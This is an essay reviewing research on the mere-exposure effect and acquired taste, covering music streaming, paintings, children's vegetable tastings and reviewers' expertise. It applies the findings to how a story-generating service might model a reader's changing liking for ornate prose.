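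If the difference between close and casual listening also applies to prose, Ana might tire of a passage she studies within a single session but keep warming to an audiobook she plays while cooking. However, nobody in these experiments was reading prose, and it is harder to read without paying attention than to listen that way.

### Listeners who choose their own replays

Sguerra and colleagues at the music streaming service Deezer studied people who mostly decided for themselves how often to hear a song, rather than having an experimenter decide, as in a laboratory. They followed 124 songs from seven albums released on 19 November 2021 for two months, and kept the 125,000 users who had started at least one of the songs 40 times. They counted a start as a listen if the user stayed with the song for at least 30 seconds, and measured interest by the share of starts at each exposure that became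 listens.

Interest in the new songs rose over the first exposures, then slowly declined. The researchers fitted a curve with a squared term, like the one above, and it peaked at 12 exposures. They repeated the analysis with 360 songs from classic rock albums at least 25 years old, including *Dark Side of the Moon* and *Nevermind*. Interest in these only fell. Berlyne's account predicts both results, because a person who has known a song for years is already used to it and can only tire of it.

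Based on the published coefficients, the fitted curve rises only slightly, from about a 79 per cent chance of a listen on the second exposure to a peak less than one percentage point higher. By the fortieth exposure, the chance is about 75 per cent. Sguerra and colleagues acknowledge that the curve doesn't fit the data closely. Still, a service would be wrong to expect interest in a new song to rise sharply over a dozen plays.

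The researchers followed the same users up to 40 exposures, which ruled out the possibility that the fall occurred because the keenest listeners left partway through. But this method also excludes everybody who gave up after five plays. The researchers point out that the users they followed were mostly fans, so the figures are of little use for predicting how quickly an ordinary listener gets bored. Later plays also came later in the two months, so part of the decline may reflect the passage of time or competition from other new releases.

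A further problem is that users choose their replays. Someone who loves a song plays it more, so frequent plays can be a result of liking as well as a cause of it. Users can also leave a song alone when they tire of it and return when they want to hear it again, which gives satiation time to wear off. If a generator controls when Ana sees a passage again, she can't take these breaks, and her liking could fall sooner than in the streaming data. An operator could test this by letting some readers choose their own repeats and scheduling the same number for others.

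### The disagreement about sounds

These results seem to contradict Montoya and colleagues, who found no inverted U for sounds. Sguerra and colleagues report that the fitted curve for sounds had the opposite shape, falling first and then rising. But a review of more than a century of research on musical preference counted 50 of 57 studies as compatible with the inverted U.

That count is weaker evidence for an inverted U than it looks, because the reviewers also accepted studies that showed only part of the curve. A steady rise could be the left side of the curve and a steady fall the right side, so few results would have counted against an inverted U.

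Some of the disagreement may come from the number of exposures. Szpunar and colleagues found about 20 earlier studies of music, but only two went beyond 20 presentations, so most would have missed a late decline. The type of sound matters too, since an analysis of sounds in general combines bare tones with real music, and background listening with close attention. These differences could hide or flatten an inverted U, but they don't explain why liking would fall first and recover later.

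The spacing of plays might also affect liking. When listeners heard pieces of music 28 times each over about four weeks, their liking kept rising, for the simplest pieces as well as the most complex. The close listeners in Szpunar and colleagues' experiment heard their most frequent excerpts 32 times in less than 40 minutes, and their initial gain in liking disappeared. But interest also fell among Deezer's users, whose 40 plays took place over two months, and the three studies differ in too many other ways to show whether rest prevents the decline. For now, an operator can expect liking for a new piece of music to rise at first but should not program in a fall after any fixed number of plays.

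### When the effect fails to appear

*Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often* (Young, 2022) describes four experiments by Jason Chow and colleagues. The researchers had hoped to help older people settle into care homes by showing them photographs of staff and other residents in advance. Each experiment had 50 participants aged 18 to 35 and 50 aged about 65 to 80. Participants saw 24 neutral faces, some more often than others, and identified the gender of each to make sure they paid attention. After a break of five to ten minutes, they saw these faces and 24 new ones, and rated how much they thought they would like each person.

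Repetition made no difference to liking in either age group, and the researchers report substantial evidence against an effect in each experiment. Both groups preferred younger faces to older ones, so the ratings were sensitive enough to detect a preference.

Zajonc had found the effect with photographs of men, although less consistently than with words. Chow and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to say they like or dislike someone based on a face, but would not be reluctant to judge a song or picture. They also suggest that the effect may be one that shrinks as researchers test more varied groups of people. Their result makes it risky to assume that each repetition will increase liking for new material by a fixed amount, although it doesn't overturn the findings for music and images.

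### One work and one person

In Mrkva and Van Boven's first experiment, average liking rose with repetition, but the averages are a poor predictor of any single judgment. On a scale from −3 to 3, people gave an average rating of −0.28 to items they had not seen, 0.05 to items seen three times and 0.30 to items seen nine times. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If we treat the ratings as independent and normally distributed, a person would rate an item seen nine times above an unseen one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if exposure had no effect.

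Suppose nine readings of an ornate passage raise Ana's liking by 0.6 points, about the average gain in that experiment, and the noise in her ratings again has a standard deviation of 1 point. If she rates the passage once at the start and once at the end, her second rating will be lower than her first about a third of the time, even though she likes the passage more.

The operator could instead choose twenty passages, have Ana reread ten of them at random and leave the other ten alone, and compare the changes. This comparison has the same 1.24-point threshold as the earlier test for drift, which used two sets of ten. It would detect a true gain of 0.6 points only about one time in six. He will therefore do better to start from the average curve for many readers and adjust it slowly as Ana's own ratings come in. (Sguerra and colleagues later built a model called Ex2Vec around curves of this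 kind.)

The average curve should also depend on the work. Even among four songs from Adele's album *30*, which presumably attracted many of the same listeners, interest peaked after different numbers of plays. Ana's liking is most likely to rise for passages that are new to her, fairly complex, and neither loved nor hated at the start. Her liking for a passage she already knows by heart is more likely to fall. Whether liking rises as much for a badly written passage as for a good one is a separate question.

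### From a work to its style

Sguerra and colleagues note that people seldom return to a book more than a couple of times. Ana may read hundreds of plain stories in a year without reading any of them twice, so her repeated exposure is mostly to a style. Predicting her taste depends on whether liking for particular works extends to new works of the same kind.

There are some reasons to expect that repeated exposure to some items also raises liking for similar ones. Gordon and Holyoak (1983) argue that people in mere-exposure experiments probably do more than build up a feeling towards each item. If Ana is also learning how ornate sentences work, the next ornate story should be easier to follow and perhaps more enjoyable. Zajonc and his associates later claimed that exposure can raise liking for other items and improve a person's general mood, but they limited the claim to items shown too briefly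 for people to notice, so it is hard to apply to stories. In the four-week listening experiment, the best predictor of liking was whether people had listened to similar music before. However, people choose the music they listen to, so this familiarity may be a result of their taste.

Another early experiment suggests that at least part of the gain in liking is specific to the work people have seen. In 1937 Abraham Maslow showed people 15 paintings by great masters four days in a row. Six days later he showed them the same paintings mixed with 15 unfamiliar ones matched by artist, and people preferred the ones they knew. If the gain had carried over fully to each artist's other work, people would have liked both sets equally. Zajonc warned that early studies like this one often had poor controls.

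Most experiments since then can't measure the spread, because they subtract the ratings of new items from those of familiar items of the same kind. If hearing six orchestral excerpts makes a listener fonder of orchestral music in general, her ratings of the new excerpts rise too, and the subtraction removes that part of the change.

A service could measure this by randomly assigning half its readers to ornate stories for a month and the other half to plain ones. Both halves would then rate the same new passages, some plain and some ornate. If the readers of ornate stories rated the ornate passages higher, relative to the plain ones, than the other half did, liking would have spread to the style. If their relative ratings were lower, boredom would have spread instead. As with any apparent change of taste, the service should repeat the ratings a few weeks later.

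## Deciding whether poor work also gains from exposure

Most experiments on mere exposure use nonsense words, invented written characters or other material that is neither good nor bad. Stories differ in quality, and a generator may well give Ana a mediocre one every evening. Her ratings will climb even though the stories haven't improved if repetition raises liking whatever the quality, but they should fall if it makes faults easier to notice. The debate over which happens has mainly been about paintings.

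### Impressionist paintings in library books

Cutting (2003) studied whether everyday exposure affects which paintings people like. He took 66 works from the collection of Gustave Caillebotte, a French painter who bought his friends' Impressionist pictures, and paired each with another work by the same artist that was similar in style, date and subject. To estimate how often people had seen these 132 images, he and an assistant spent 20 months searching Cornell University's libraries and found 4,232 reproductions in 980 books. Some images appeared only twice, while Renoir's *Bal du Moulin de la Galette* appeared 282 times.

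Cutting then showed the pairs to 166 students, who chose the image they liked better in each. They picked the more often reproduced one 59 per cent of the time. Like Zajonc, he measured exposure on a logarithmic scale:

difference in exposure = ln(reproductions of A + 1) − ln(reproductions of B + 1)

Caillebotte painted two versions of workmen scraping a floor. One appeared 61 times and the other 10 times, a difference of 1.73 on this scale. The more common version was preferred by 77 per cent of students. Renoir's *Bal* and his *Luncheon of the Boating Party*, which had 192 reproductions, are further apart in raw numbers but differ by only 0.38 on the scale, and 54 per cent preferred the *Bal*. Across the pairs, difference in exposure correlated with preference at 0.54, and so accounted for about 29 per cent of the variation in preference.

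The students said they recognised fewer than 3 per cent of the images, and their preferences didn't depend on whether they recognised a picture or had studied art history. The result held for a small group of academics and graduate students (57 per cent) and for another class (58 per cent). Neither the complexity of the paintings nor how typical they seemed of Impressionism explained the result.

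However, publishers may reproduce some paintings more often because those paintings are better, and students may prefer them for the same reason. In the first of two replies, Cutting showed some of the pairs to children aged 6 to 9, who had had little time to come across Impressionist art. They chose the more common image only 51 per cent of the time. The age groups agreed with one another and seemed to like bright colours, so they weren't choosing at random. But quality could still explain the students' preferences, because children may also be worse than adults at recognising a good painting.

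His second reply is stronger. At the start of 21 lectures, he showed a new class 12 or 13 paintings for about two seconds each, without comment. By the end of the course, the less reproduced painting in each of 51 pairs had appeared four times and its partner once. When 116 students then chose between them, they picked the more reproduced painting 48 per cent of the time. A class that chose from the same pairs without these showings had picked it 57 per cent of the time. The share fell in 41 of the 50 pairs in which it changed. If we treat each class as a single chooser under the Bradley-Terry rule, the three extra showings moved the difference in scores by about 0.36. That is less than a third of the 1.2-point gap between Ana's plain story and her ornate thriller, but a system fitting her vector could still wrongly attribute it to taste.

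The comparison class had taken the course two years earlier, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, showing a painting more often doesn't make it better, so students who judged only quality should have made the same choices as the earlier class. Cutting acknowledges that quality could have contributed alongside exposure, but he prefers to explain the results by exposure alone because that takes one process instead of two.

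### What Cutting claimed about the canon

Cutting argues that mere exposure helps keep paintings in the canon, the set of works that a culture most admires. Museums and publishers repeatedly show people the same works, people come to like them, and their enthusiasm encourages museums and publishers to keep showing them. Students somewhat preferred paintings from the Musée d'Orsay in Paris, but this preference disappeared once he accounted for how often books reproduced them.

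Cutting assumes that works in the canon deserve their place, but he thinks many obscure works deserve it equally and that historical accident did much to decide which ones got in. In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, he later listed exposure as one of six mechanisms, along with early purchases by collectors, gifts to museums and publicity. He did not claim that artistic quality is an illusion, but left it out of his account because he didn't know how to measure it.

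### The experiment with Kinkade and Millais

*Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (Meskin, Phelan and colleagues, 2013) gives two possible explanations for these results. People may come to like whatever they see most, in which case quality has little to do with taste, or exposure may only affect which of several works of similar quality they prefer. Cutting's studies can't show which explanation is right because they only used paintings by admired artists.

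The researchers therefore added paintings they considered bad. Over a semester, undergraduates saw landscapes by John Everett Millais, a respected English painter of the nineteenth century, and Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work one reviewer called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". There were 48 Kinkades and 12 Millais paintings, and students saw some of them once and others five times. A control group saw each painting only once. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10:

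| Painter | Control group | Group with repeated exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Kinkade | 5.8 | 4.92 |
| Millais | 5.22 | 5.67 |

Meskin and colleagues argue that the effect of exposure depends on how good the painting is. A person who sees a good painting several times gradually notices what is good about it, and so likes it more. With a bad painting, she has more chances to notice what is wrong. On this view, Cutting's students grew fonder of the lesser-known Impressionist paintings because the paintings were good, and exposure only helped them to see it.

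The ratings support this less strongly than they appear to. The fall of 0.88 points for Kinkade was statistically significant, but the rise of 0.45 for Millais was not. The argument depends on the difference between the two changes, 1.33 points, which wasn't significant either. The researchers attributed this to their small sample. The study also used only a quarter as many Millais paintings as Kinkades, which makes the Millais averages less precise.

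The comparison between paintings that the same students had seen once and five times supports the argument even less. Students liked the more familiar paintings less for both artists, though again only the Kinkade result was significant. A University of Leeds press release, *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, nonetheless quotes Matthew Kieran, one of the researchers, as saying that students liked Millais's paintings more after exposure. Meskin is more careful in *Bad Art*, saying only that exposure to bad art "may decrease liking for it".

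### Other explanations for the fall

Cutting argues that we can't generalise from one bad artist to all bad art. The students might have tired of something peculiar to Kinkade and unrelated to quality, such as his glowing light. Cutting would want at least two bad artists with similar results and at least two good ones, all from the same period so that style varies less. He accepts, though, that exposure may work differently for good and bad art. The raters were also all undergraduates, and someone who chose a Kinkade print for her living room might react quite differently to daily exposure.

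Students could also have become satiated with Kinkade's style, because there were four times as many of his paintings as of Millais's. Five showings over a semester don't seem enough to make people tire of a particular picture, given that four showings increased liking for the Impressionist paintings in Cutting's study. The Kinkades may also be easier to take in, and Berlyne's two-factor account predicts that liking for simple things peaks sooner. Testing the same students again after some months without Kinkade would have shown whether their liking recovered.

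Initial liking is harder to separate from quality. Some researchers have found that exposure strengthens people's first reaction. Cutting cites a 1972 study by Brickman and colleagues in which the effect depended on whether that reaction was favourable. *Mere Exposure Leads to Less Liking for Negative Stimuli*, a 2019 conference poster by Pestonji-Dixon, Graf and Tran, also reported that people liked negative images less after exposure. If people usually dislike bad art from the start, their liking could fall because exposure strengthens that dislike, not because they notice more faults.

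This explanation doesn't fit the Kinkade result well. The control group rated his paintings slightly above the scale's midpoint of 5.5 and significantly higher than Millais's, so exaggerating that first impression should have raised the ratings of Kinkade's paintings. Meskin and colleagues also deny that the paintings were "negative" in the psychologists' sense.

But the same ratings raise the question of how the researchers knew which paintings were bad. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* argues that they assumed what they needed to prove, and suggests calling a work bad if people rate it below average on first seeing it. By that standard, Kinkade would rank above Millais. This definition would also equate quality with initial liking, so no experiment could separate their effects.

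Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *How do you know if ‘bad’ art really is bad?*, propose exposure as a rough test of quality. If people like a work less after seeing it repeatedly, it is probably bad. They had considered using paintings by Armen Eloyan in a follow-up experiment, but dropped them because they came to like the paintings. This is circular if the aim is to find out how exposure affects bad art, because researchers who discard every work they come to like can never find a bad work that people like more with exposure.

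Meskin and colleagues said in 2013 that they were running follow-ups online, but no replication seems to have been published. For now, their experiment is some evidence that exposure doesn't always raise liking, but much weaker evidence that quality decides whether liking rises or falls.

### New works and generated works

In *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism*, Nanay discusses two further problems with applying any of this to Ana. Students in these experiments judged paintings at a glance, often in less than a second. The philosopher Richard Wollheim spent about two hours with a painting before he felt able to judge it. First impressions probably have some bearing on considered judgments, but faults in a story often emerge slowly. Ana might need several pages to find that a character has no motive, so the view that exposure reveals quality could fit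 prose better than paintings seen for a few seconds.

The second problem is that the experimenters repeated the same pictures. Seeing one landscape by Alfred Sisley four times may make a student like it more without changing how much she likes another Sisley. Nanay therefore argues that we can't draw general conclusions about taste from the results. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* replies that this doesn't matter for the canon, which consists of particular works such as the *Mona Lisa*. Ana, however, reads a new story each evening, so the problem matters a great deal in her case.

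Some evidence suggests that liking can spread from things people have seen to similar things they haven't. Nanay cites an experiment in which people who had seen several faces came to prefer a blend of those faces that they had never seen. Cutting cites another in which liking for repeated Chinese characters and polygons spread to new ones of the same kind, although the effect was smaller. He suggests testing this with paintings by showing people many Sisley landscapes, then testing them on unfamiliar Sisleys and on landscapes by Pissarro.

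Few studies have tested repeated exposure to generated art. In *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences*, Smith (2025) repeatedly showed people surrealist paintings made by an AI system and asked how much they liked each one and how authentic it seemed. These studies were mainly about authenticity. In the first, repetition made people more likely to think that a human had made the paintings, but the effect did not replicate in a larger sample. In separate experiments with abstract paintings, repetition did not increase liking, and three repetitions made people feel less moved. None of the experiments by Cutting, Meskin and Smith tested generated music or prose.

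### What a daily reader should experience

Suppose Ana reads a competent but mediocre story from the generator every day for three months. The rival views lead to different predictions, provided that the effects carry over from one story to the next:

| View | Mediocre stories | Good stories read as often | After a month's break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure raises liking regardless of quality | Liking rises | Liking rises about as much | Some of the gain may last |
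| Exposure reveals quality | Liking falls | Liking rises | The changes should mostly last |
| Repetition causes satiation | Liking falls | Liking also falls | Liking recovers |
| Exposure strengthens first impressions | Rises if she liked them at first, falls if she didn't | Follows the same rule | The changes may last |

The first view goes further than Cutting's, since he says only that people prefer what they have seen more often when all else is equal. He could accept that a good story would still please Ana more than a mediocre one. But his results suggest that regular exposure to mediocre stories could narrow the difference, especially if she seldom reads anything else.

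If Ana's ratings of the mediocre stories fall from 4.0 to 3.4 on a 7-point scale, the drop alone doesn't show whether she noticed faults or tired of the style. If her ratings return to 4.0 after a month of other reading, she more likely tired of the style.

Some faults exist only because of repetition. Suppose most of the generator's stories end with somebody looking out of a window. The first such ending may be good, and the thirtieth may annoy a regular reader. She has noticed that the generator repeats itself, which doesn't mean the first story was bad. The operator can check by giving that story to people who have never used the service. If they like the ending, he should make the generator more varied instead of improving each story.

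To compare the explanations properly, a service could randomly assign readers to four groups. Two would read good stories and two mediocre ones, with one group of each kind reading many and the other only a few. All would then rate unfamiliar stories of the kind they had read, and rate another set after a month's break. The quantity of interest is:

effect of quality = (good, many − good, few) − (mediocre, many − mediocre, few)

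Each term is a group's average rating. A positive result would mean exposure helps good stories more than mediocre ones. The stories should come from several writers or generators to meet Cutting's objection. Editors who don't know the hypothesis should grade them. Other readers could rate the stories beforehand, so the service could choose good and mediocre ones with similar initial appeal.

The test needs many readers. Suppose readers' average ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the service wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 points at the 5 per cent significance level. Comparing two groups takes about 141 readers in each, or 282 altogether. Testing whether the effect of exposure depends on quality takes about 282 readers in each of four groups, or more than 1,100 altogether, because the estimate combines four averages, each with its own chance error.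 A study large enough to detect a change in liking for mediocre stories may therefore be far too small to show that the change depended on quality.

Until somebody runs such a test, an operator shouldn't treat rising ratings from regular readers as proof that the stories are getting better. He can ask newcomers to compare old and new stories without telling them which are which. If Ana rates the new ones higher but the newcomers see no difference, it's more likely that Ana has changed than that the stories have improved.

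## Recognising an acquired taste and the effects of expertise

If Ana comes to enjoy ornate prose that she used to dislike, she has acquired a taste for it. Repeated reading alone could be the cause. Or she may have read ornate prose in stories whose plots she loved, and come to associate the style with that pleasure. Friends in her reading group may have admired it. She may also have learned how long sentences work, so that she can now follow them and hear their rhythm. These causes matter to an operator who wants to know whether she would have come to enjoy the style without the plots, the friends or the practice. The best controlled evidence comes from food, because researchers can offer a child a vegetable she has never eaten and measure how much she eats.

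### How many tastings it takes

In *Learning to Eat Vegetables in Early Life*, Caton, Blundell and colleagues (2014) combined trials from Britain, Denmark and France. They offered artichoke purée to 332 children aged 4 to 38 months, five to ten times each, and fitted a line to the amount each child ate across the tastings. "Learners" ate clearly more as the tastings went on. "Plate-clearers" ate a lot from the start, and "non-eaters" were still eating less than 10 grams by the fifth tasting.

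| Group | Share of children | Fitted amount at first tasting | Change per tasting | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 40% | 35 g | +17 g | 20 months |
| Plate-clearers | 21% | 119 g | +3 g | 12 months |
| Non-eaters | 16% | 4 g | 0 g | 28 months |
| Others | 23% | 63 g | +1.5 g | 17 months |

About one child in six was a non-eater, averaging less than a teaspoonful per session. Caton and colleagues point out that repetition works only if the child tastes at least a little, so many of the non-eaters had hardly had the exposure that was supposed to change their taste.

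Artichoke was new to the children but not necessarily unpleasant, whereas Maier and colleagues tested vegetables that infants already disliked. *How Infants and Young Children Learn About Food* describes how they offered 49 German infants a disliked vegetable and a liked one on alternate days for 16 days. After the eighth offering, the infants no longer ate significantly less of the disliked one. By nine months of age, 63 per cent of the disliked vegetables had become liked. Regression to the mean probably explains some of the rise in intake, since the researchers chose these vegetables because the infants disliked them. But regression would also have lowered intake of the liked vegetables, and that intake rose as well.

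Estimates of how many tastings a child needs to acquire a taste differ somewhat. *Developing Healthy Food Preferences in Preschool Children* reports increases after five tastings but says eight to ten are usually needed. In *Optimising Repeated Exposure*, a trial with daikon, a white radish, liking rose after four. Liking also rose in the control group, which had only small portions during the test sessions, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the programme of tastings.

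Parents often stop offering a food too early to find out whether an infant will come to like it. According to *Complementary Feeding Strategies to Facilitate Acceptance of Fruits and Vegetables*, they commonly offer a food fewer than five times before deciding that the infant dislikes it. One reason is that they mistake a grimace for a settled dislike. A story service that drops a style after two low ratings may be making the same mistake. However, the figure of eight to ten offers applies to vegetables, and there is no reason to expect the same number for stories.

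### Rewards and other people

People often try to get children to eat vegetables by adding something the children already like. Caton and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning children to plain purée, purée with sugar, or purée with enough sunflower oil to triple its energy content. Afterwards they measured how much plain purée each child ate. The share of learners was 46 per cent with or without sugar, but oil reduced it to 28 per cent. Judging by how much they ate, the children given oil also gained less liking for the plain purée. The oil may have filled them up or spoiled the texture.

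Reward may still be a cause of acquired tastes, because the children were hungry at each tasting and so even the plain purée brought the reward of food. The trial shows only that an extra reward added nothing to the effect of repetition. If prose works the same way, putting ornate sentences into the suspense stories Ana likes may persuade her to keep reading, much as a dip may persuade a fussy child to try a carrot, but the operator shouldn't assume that her pleasure in the suspense will make her like the sentences.

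Chilli is a harder case, because people dislike its burn from birth. Paul Rozin, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has studied how they overcome this dislike since at least 1980, when he and Schiller published *The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans*. In a Mexican village, he noticed that nearly everyone over five or six years old liked the burn. The village's animals ate chilli every day in the leftovers, yet none of them preferred it, as Improbable Research's *Some chimps like it [spiced crackers] hot* (2010) recounts. Daily exposure without harm was evidently not enough to make the animals prefer chilli.

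In WGBH's *How Do We Grow to Like the Foods We Once Hated?* (2015), Rozin says that liking chilli depends largely on how much other people have pressed or taught someone to eat it. The village fits this explanation, since children there watch adults enjoy chilli and the animals have no such example. But humans and the animals also differ in many other ways. Rozin and Keith Kennel also reported that chimpanzees acquired preferences for spicy food, so humans aren't the only species that can learn to like it.

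Regular eaters may also feel the burn less. The Scientist's *Why Do Some People Like Spicy Food?* mentions that repeated exposure may reduce sensitivity to chilli, and Rozin's lecture slides, published by Insight Cruises, include desensitisation among the mechanisms. But reduced sensitivity alone would give people no reason to seek out a strong burn. A psychology teaching clip from Macmillan reports Rozin's finding that people most like the pepper just below the one they can't bear. He suggests that they enjoy pushing their limits, provided they feel safe.

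### Learning a new musical system

A piece of music has much more structure to learn than a vegetable does. Most adults have absorbed the patterns of their own musical culture since childhood, so it is difficult to observe them learning. Kathios, Sachs and colleagues (2024), in *Generating New Musical Preferences From Multilevel Mapping of Predictions to Reward*, avoided this problem by composing melodies in the Bohlen-Pierce scale, which no mainstream musical culture uses. The scale repeats where the frequency of a note triples, whereas most musical systems repeat at the octave, where the frequency doubles.

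In each of the first four studies, about 165 adults heard 20-second melodies up to 14 or 16 times in under half an hour. They pressed a key whenever a note wobbled, which showed that they were paying attention. They then rated each melody from 1 to 6, along with a version whose ending broke the rules of the scale. The test also included two melodies they had not heard before, so that a preference for endings that followed the rules could come from knowing those rules but not from remembering the melody.

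People liked melodies more when they had heard them more often and when the ending followed the rules. The ending also mattered more for melodies they had heard more often. The researchers found this interaction across all 667 listeners, but in only one of the four studies on its own. Exposure and endings together accounted for only about 0.4 per cent of the variation in liking, so half an hour of learning changed taste very little.

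The third of listeners who scored lowest on a questionnaire about pleasure in music became familiar with the melodies as readily as everyone else, but their liking rose at first and then fell, while other listeners' liking kept rising. Knowing what comes next in a melody is therefore not enough to produce an acquired taste.

Learning may still help explain why difficult works become enjoyable. *Predictive processes shape individual musical preferences* found in two large samples that people prefer melodies of intermediate predictability. As a listener learns a style, she can predict more of it, so a piece that once seemed chaotic should become moderately predictable and more enjoyable, while a simple piece should become too predictable and dull. If prose works the same way, learning could explain both Ana's liking for ornate stories and her boredom with plain ones.

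### The economists' stock of past consumption

Economists have described the same process without saying much about the psychology. Stigler and Becker, in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), treated past listening as a kind of capital. A person who has heard a lot of music gets more out of the next hour of it, just as a trained worker gets more done in an hour. Becker and Kevin Murphy extended the idea in "A Theory of Rational Addiction" (1988). According to ArtsJournal's *Gary Becker, the economic way of thinking, and the arts* (2014), Becker always began by assuming that people weigh costs and respond to incentives. In the 1988 theory, they also consider how today's consumption will affect their later enjoyment.

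A simple version needs two equations:

stock next time = (1 − f) × stock now + amount consumed now

enjoyment = a + b × stock now

Here f is the share of the stock that fades between occasions, a is the enjoyment of a complete beginner, and b is the extra enjoyment from each unit of stock.

Suppose, as an illustration, that Ana gets 5 points of enjoyment from a plain story, and that this never changes because she has read so many. She gets only 3 from her first ornate story. Each ornate story adds 1 to her stock, a tenth of the stock fades before the next one, and each unit of stock is worth 0.4 points:

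| Ornate story | Stock before reading | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 3.0 |
| 2nd | 1.00 | 3.4 |
| 3rd | 1.90 | 3.8 |
| 5th | 3.44 | 4.4 |
| 7th | 4.69 | 4.9 |
| 8th | 5.22 | 5.1 |

Ana starts to enjoy the ornate story more than the plain one at the eighth reading. By then she has lost nearly 7 points of enjoyment compared with reading plain stories, and she doesn't make up the loss until the seventeenth reading. Ornate stories are still the better choice if she expects to read for years. But if she always chooses the story she will enjoy most that night, she will keep picking plain ones and never learn that she could come to enjoy ornate ones more.

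The model also describes people who never acquire the taste. With steady reading, the stock levels off at 1/f, so enjoyment levels off at a + b/f. For Ana this is 3 + 0.4/0.1 = 7. If a quarter of her stock faded between stories instead of a tenth, perhaps because she read ornate prose only occasionally, her enjoyment would level off at 4.6, and she would still prefer plain prose.

Stigler and Becker concluded from this that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", and that only the stock changes. Mises Daily objects that they have defined changes of taste out of existence. The objection is fair as a point about the word "taste", but an operator can use the equations without accepting the conclusion. If the pattern of Ana's likings has changed permanently, her taste has changed in the ordinary sense of the word.

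The assumption that enjoyment always grows with consumption is a more serious weakness. It cannot account for satiation, or for a child who tastes artichoke ten times without coming to like it more. *Demand* (2011), a chapter on demand for the arts, mentions a related approach, learning by consuming, in which people must try things to find out what they like. On that view, further reading could just as well teach Ana that she doesn't like ornate prose.

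### Why comparing experts with beginners is misleading

Psychologists often study expertise by comparing experts with non-experts. *Familiarity and Novelty in Aesthetic Preference* cites several studies in which art experts and lay viewers agreed about representational paintings but differed over abstract ones. Training may have changed how the experts judge abstract art, but people who already like abstract art are also more likely to study it, so the difference may have existed before the training.

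Suppose 100 people join a reading site. Twenty of them rate ornate prose 5 from the first day, the other eighty rate it 3, and nobody's rating ever changes. The twenty enjoy themselves and become experts, while the eighty leave. A researcher then compares the experts, who average 5, with a new intake with the same mix of tastes, which averages 3.4. The difference of 1.6 points comes entirely from who stayed, but it could be mistaken for an effect of experience. Measuring more experts and beginners won't remove this error. The researcher has to follow the same people, including those who leave, or teach a randomly chosen group and compare it with one that receives no teaching.

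### Reviewers who became experts

*From Amateurs to Connoisseurs* (McAuley and Leskovec, 2013) was an early large-scale attempt to track how individual people's tastes change as they gain experience. McAuley and Leskovec collected 15 million ratings by about 1.1 million users from two beer sites, a wine site, and Amazon's film and gourmet food sections. Earlier recommendation systems had modelled change by calendar date, so two people who rated a film in the same month shared the same settings. McAuley and Leskovec instead modelled change on a separate timeline for each person.

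They started with a standard recommender, which predicts a rating from the user's average, the product's average and how well their features match. They then fitted five versions of it, one for each level of experience, and penalised large differences between neighbouring levels. A program assigned each rating to the level that predicted it best. The only rule was that a user could never move down a level, so some people started at the top and others never reached it. Users with fewer than 50 ratings shared a single history.

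To test the method, the researchers hid each user's latest ratings and predicted them. The squared error was on average 14 per cent lower than with a recommender that ignored time, and 10 per cent lower than with one that assumed the whole community changed together. On RateBeer, the typical error was about 0.64 points instead of 0.70 on a five-point scale. The gain is modest, but it suggests that a reviewer's own history matters more than the date.

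Beginners rated almost all lagers higher than experts did, while experts rated almost all strong ales higher. McAuley and Leskovec therefore called strong ales an acquired taste. Yet they found no products that beginners disliked and experts liked. The two groups liked and disliked nearly all the same things, but the experts' ratings were more extreme. Among types of beer, even the clearest exceptions were tiny. On one site, beginners rated unblended lambic, a sour Belgian beer, 0.019 points below average, and experts rated it 0.028 above.

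The same pattern led McAuley and Leskovec to suggest that the best products may take expertise to enjoy. However, on most of the sites, reviewers at the top level wrote more reviews than those at any other level, so their opinions weigh heavily in a product's average rating. This partly explains why beers that experts favour have high averages.

"Experience" also means only whatever changes in one direction as people write reviews. McAuley and Leskovec acknowledge this, and note that newcomers have to learn a site's customs, such as rarely scoring a wine below 85 out of 100. Experts agreed with one another more than beginners did, perhaps because they had learned to taste the same things, or perhaps because they had learned to score in the same way. Some users also started at the top level, so comparing levels still partly means comparing different people.

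Users who later left a site began at about the same level as those who stayed, but they progressed more slowly, even over their first ten ratings. They may have left because they never acquired the taste, or they may have cared less about beer to begin with. Reviewers who stopped one level short of the top wrote about as many reviews per level as the eventual experts, but spread them over a much longer time. The stock model would predict this, because people who drink less often lose more of their stock between beers, but differences in enthusiasm could also explain it.

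### Teaching people about paintings

Later studies have tested the effects of expertise by having people rate the same works before and after a short lesson. Such lessons can't make anyone a connoisseur, but researchers can at least see whether the same people's ratings changed.

Bara, Cross and Ramsey (2025), in *The role of art knowledge training on aesthetic judgements and executive functions*, had students rate 20 paintings by the Spanish Impressionist Joaquín Sorolla and 20 Realist paintings before and after watching a 22-minute video about the Sorollas. Ratings of how pleasing the paintings were, and of how well the students understood them, rose more for the Sorollas than for the Realist paintings. The Realist paintings serve as a partial control, because outside the lesson the students had seen both sets equally often. This control can't rule out politeness, since students who had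 just heard an art historian praise a painting for a minute may have felt obliged to rate it higher.

In a second experiment, Bara and colleagues randomly assigned students to videos of about 5, 10, 16 or 22 minutes and analysed ratings from 480 of them. The two longest videos raised ratings of understanding and skill for the Sorolla paintings more than the shortest did. The researchers found no clear evidence that longer videos made Sorolla's paintings more pleasing relative to the Realists'.

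They also report that the gains spread to unfamiliar paintings by Sorolla and by William Merritt Chase, an American Impressionist, but not to Gauguin's. However, the students rated these extra paintings only after the lesson, and the researchers compared those ratings with earlier ratings of other paintings. The students may have liked Chase just as much before the lesson. To measure the spread, the researchers would have needed ratings of comparable unfamiliar paintings from students who had no lesson.

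*The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* shows how much such a group can matter. After a 30-minute lesson, people liked the paintings in a museum exactly as much as they had in the laboratory, while experts and people without the lesson liked them less in the museum. The lesson may therefore have prevented a fall in liking, which the trained group's ratings alone would not have shown. However, the researchers describe the lesson's effects as unclear.

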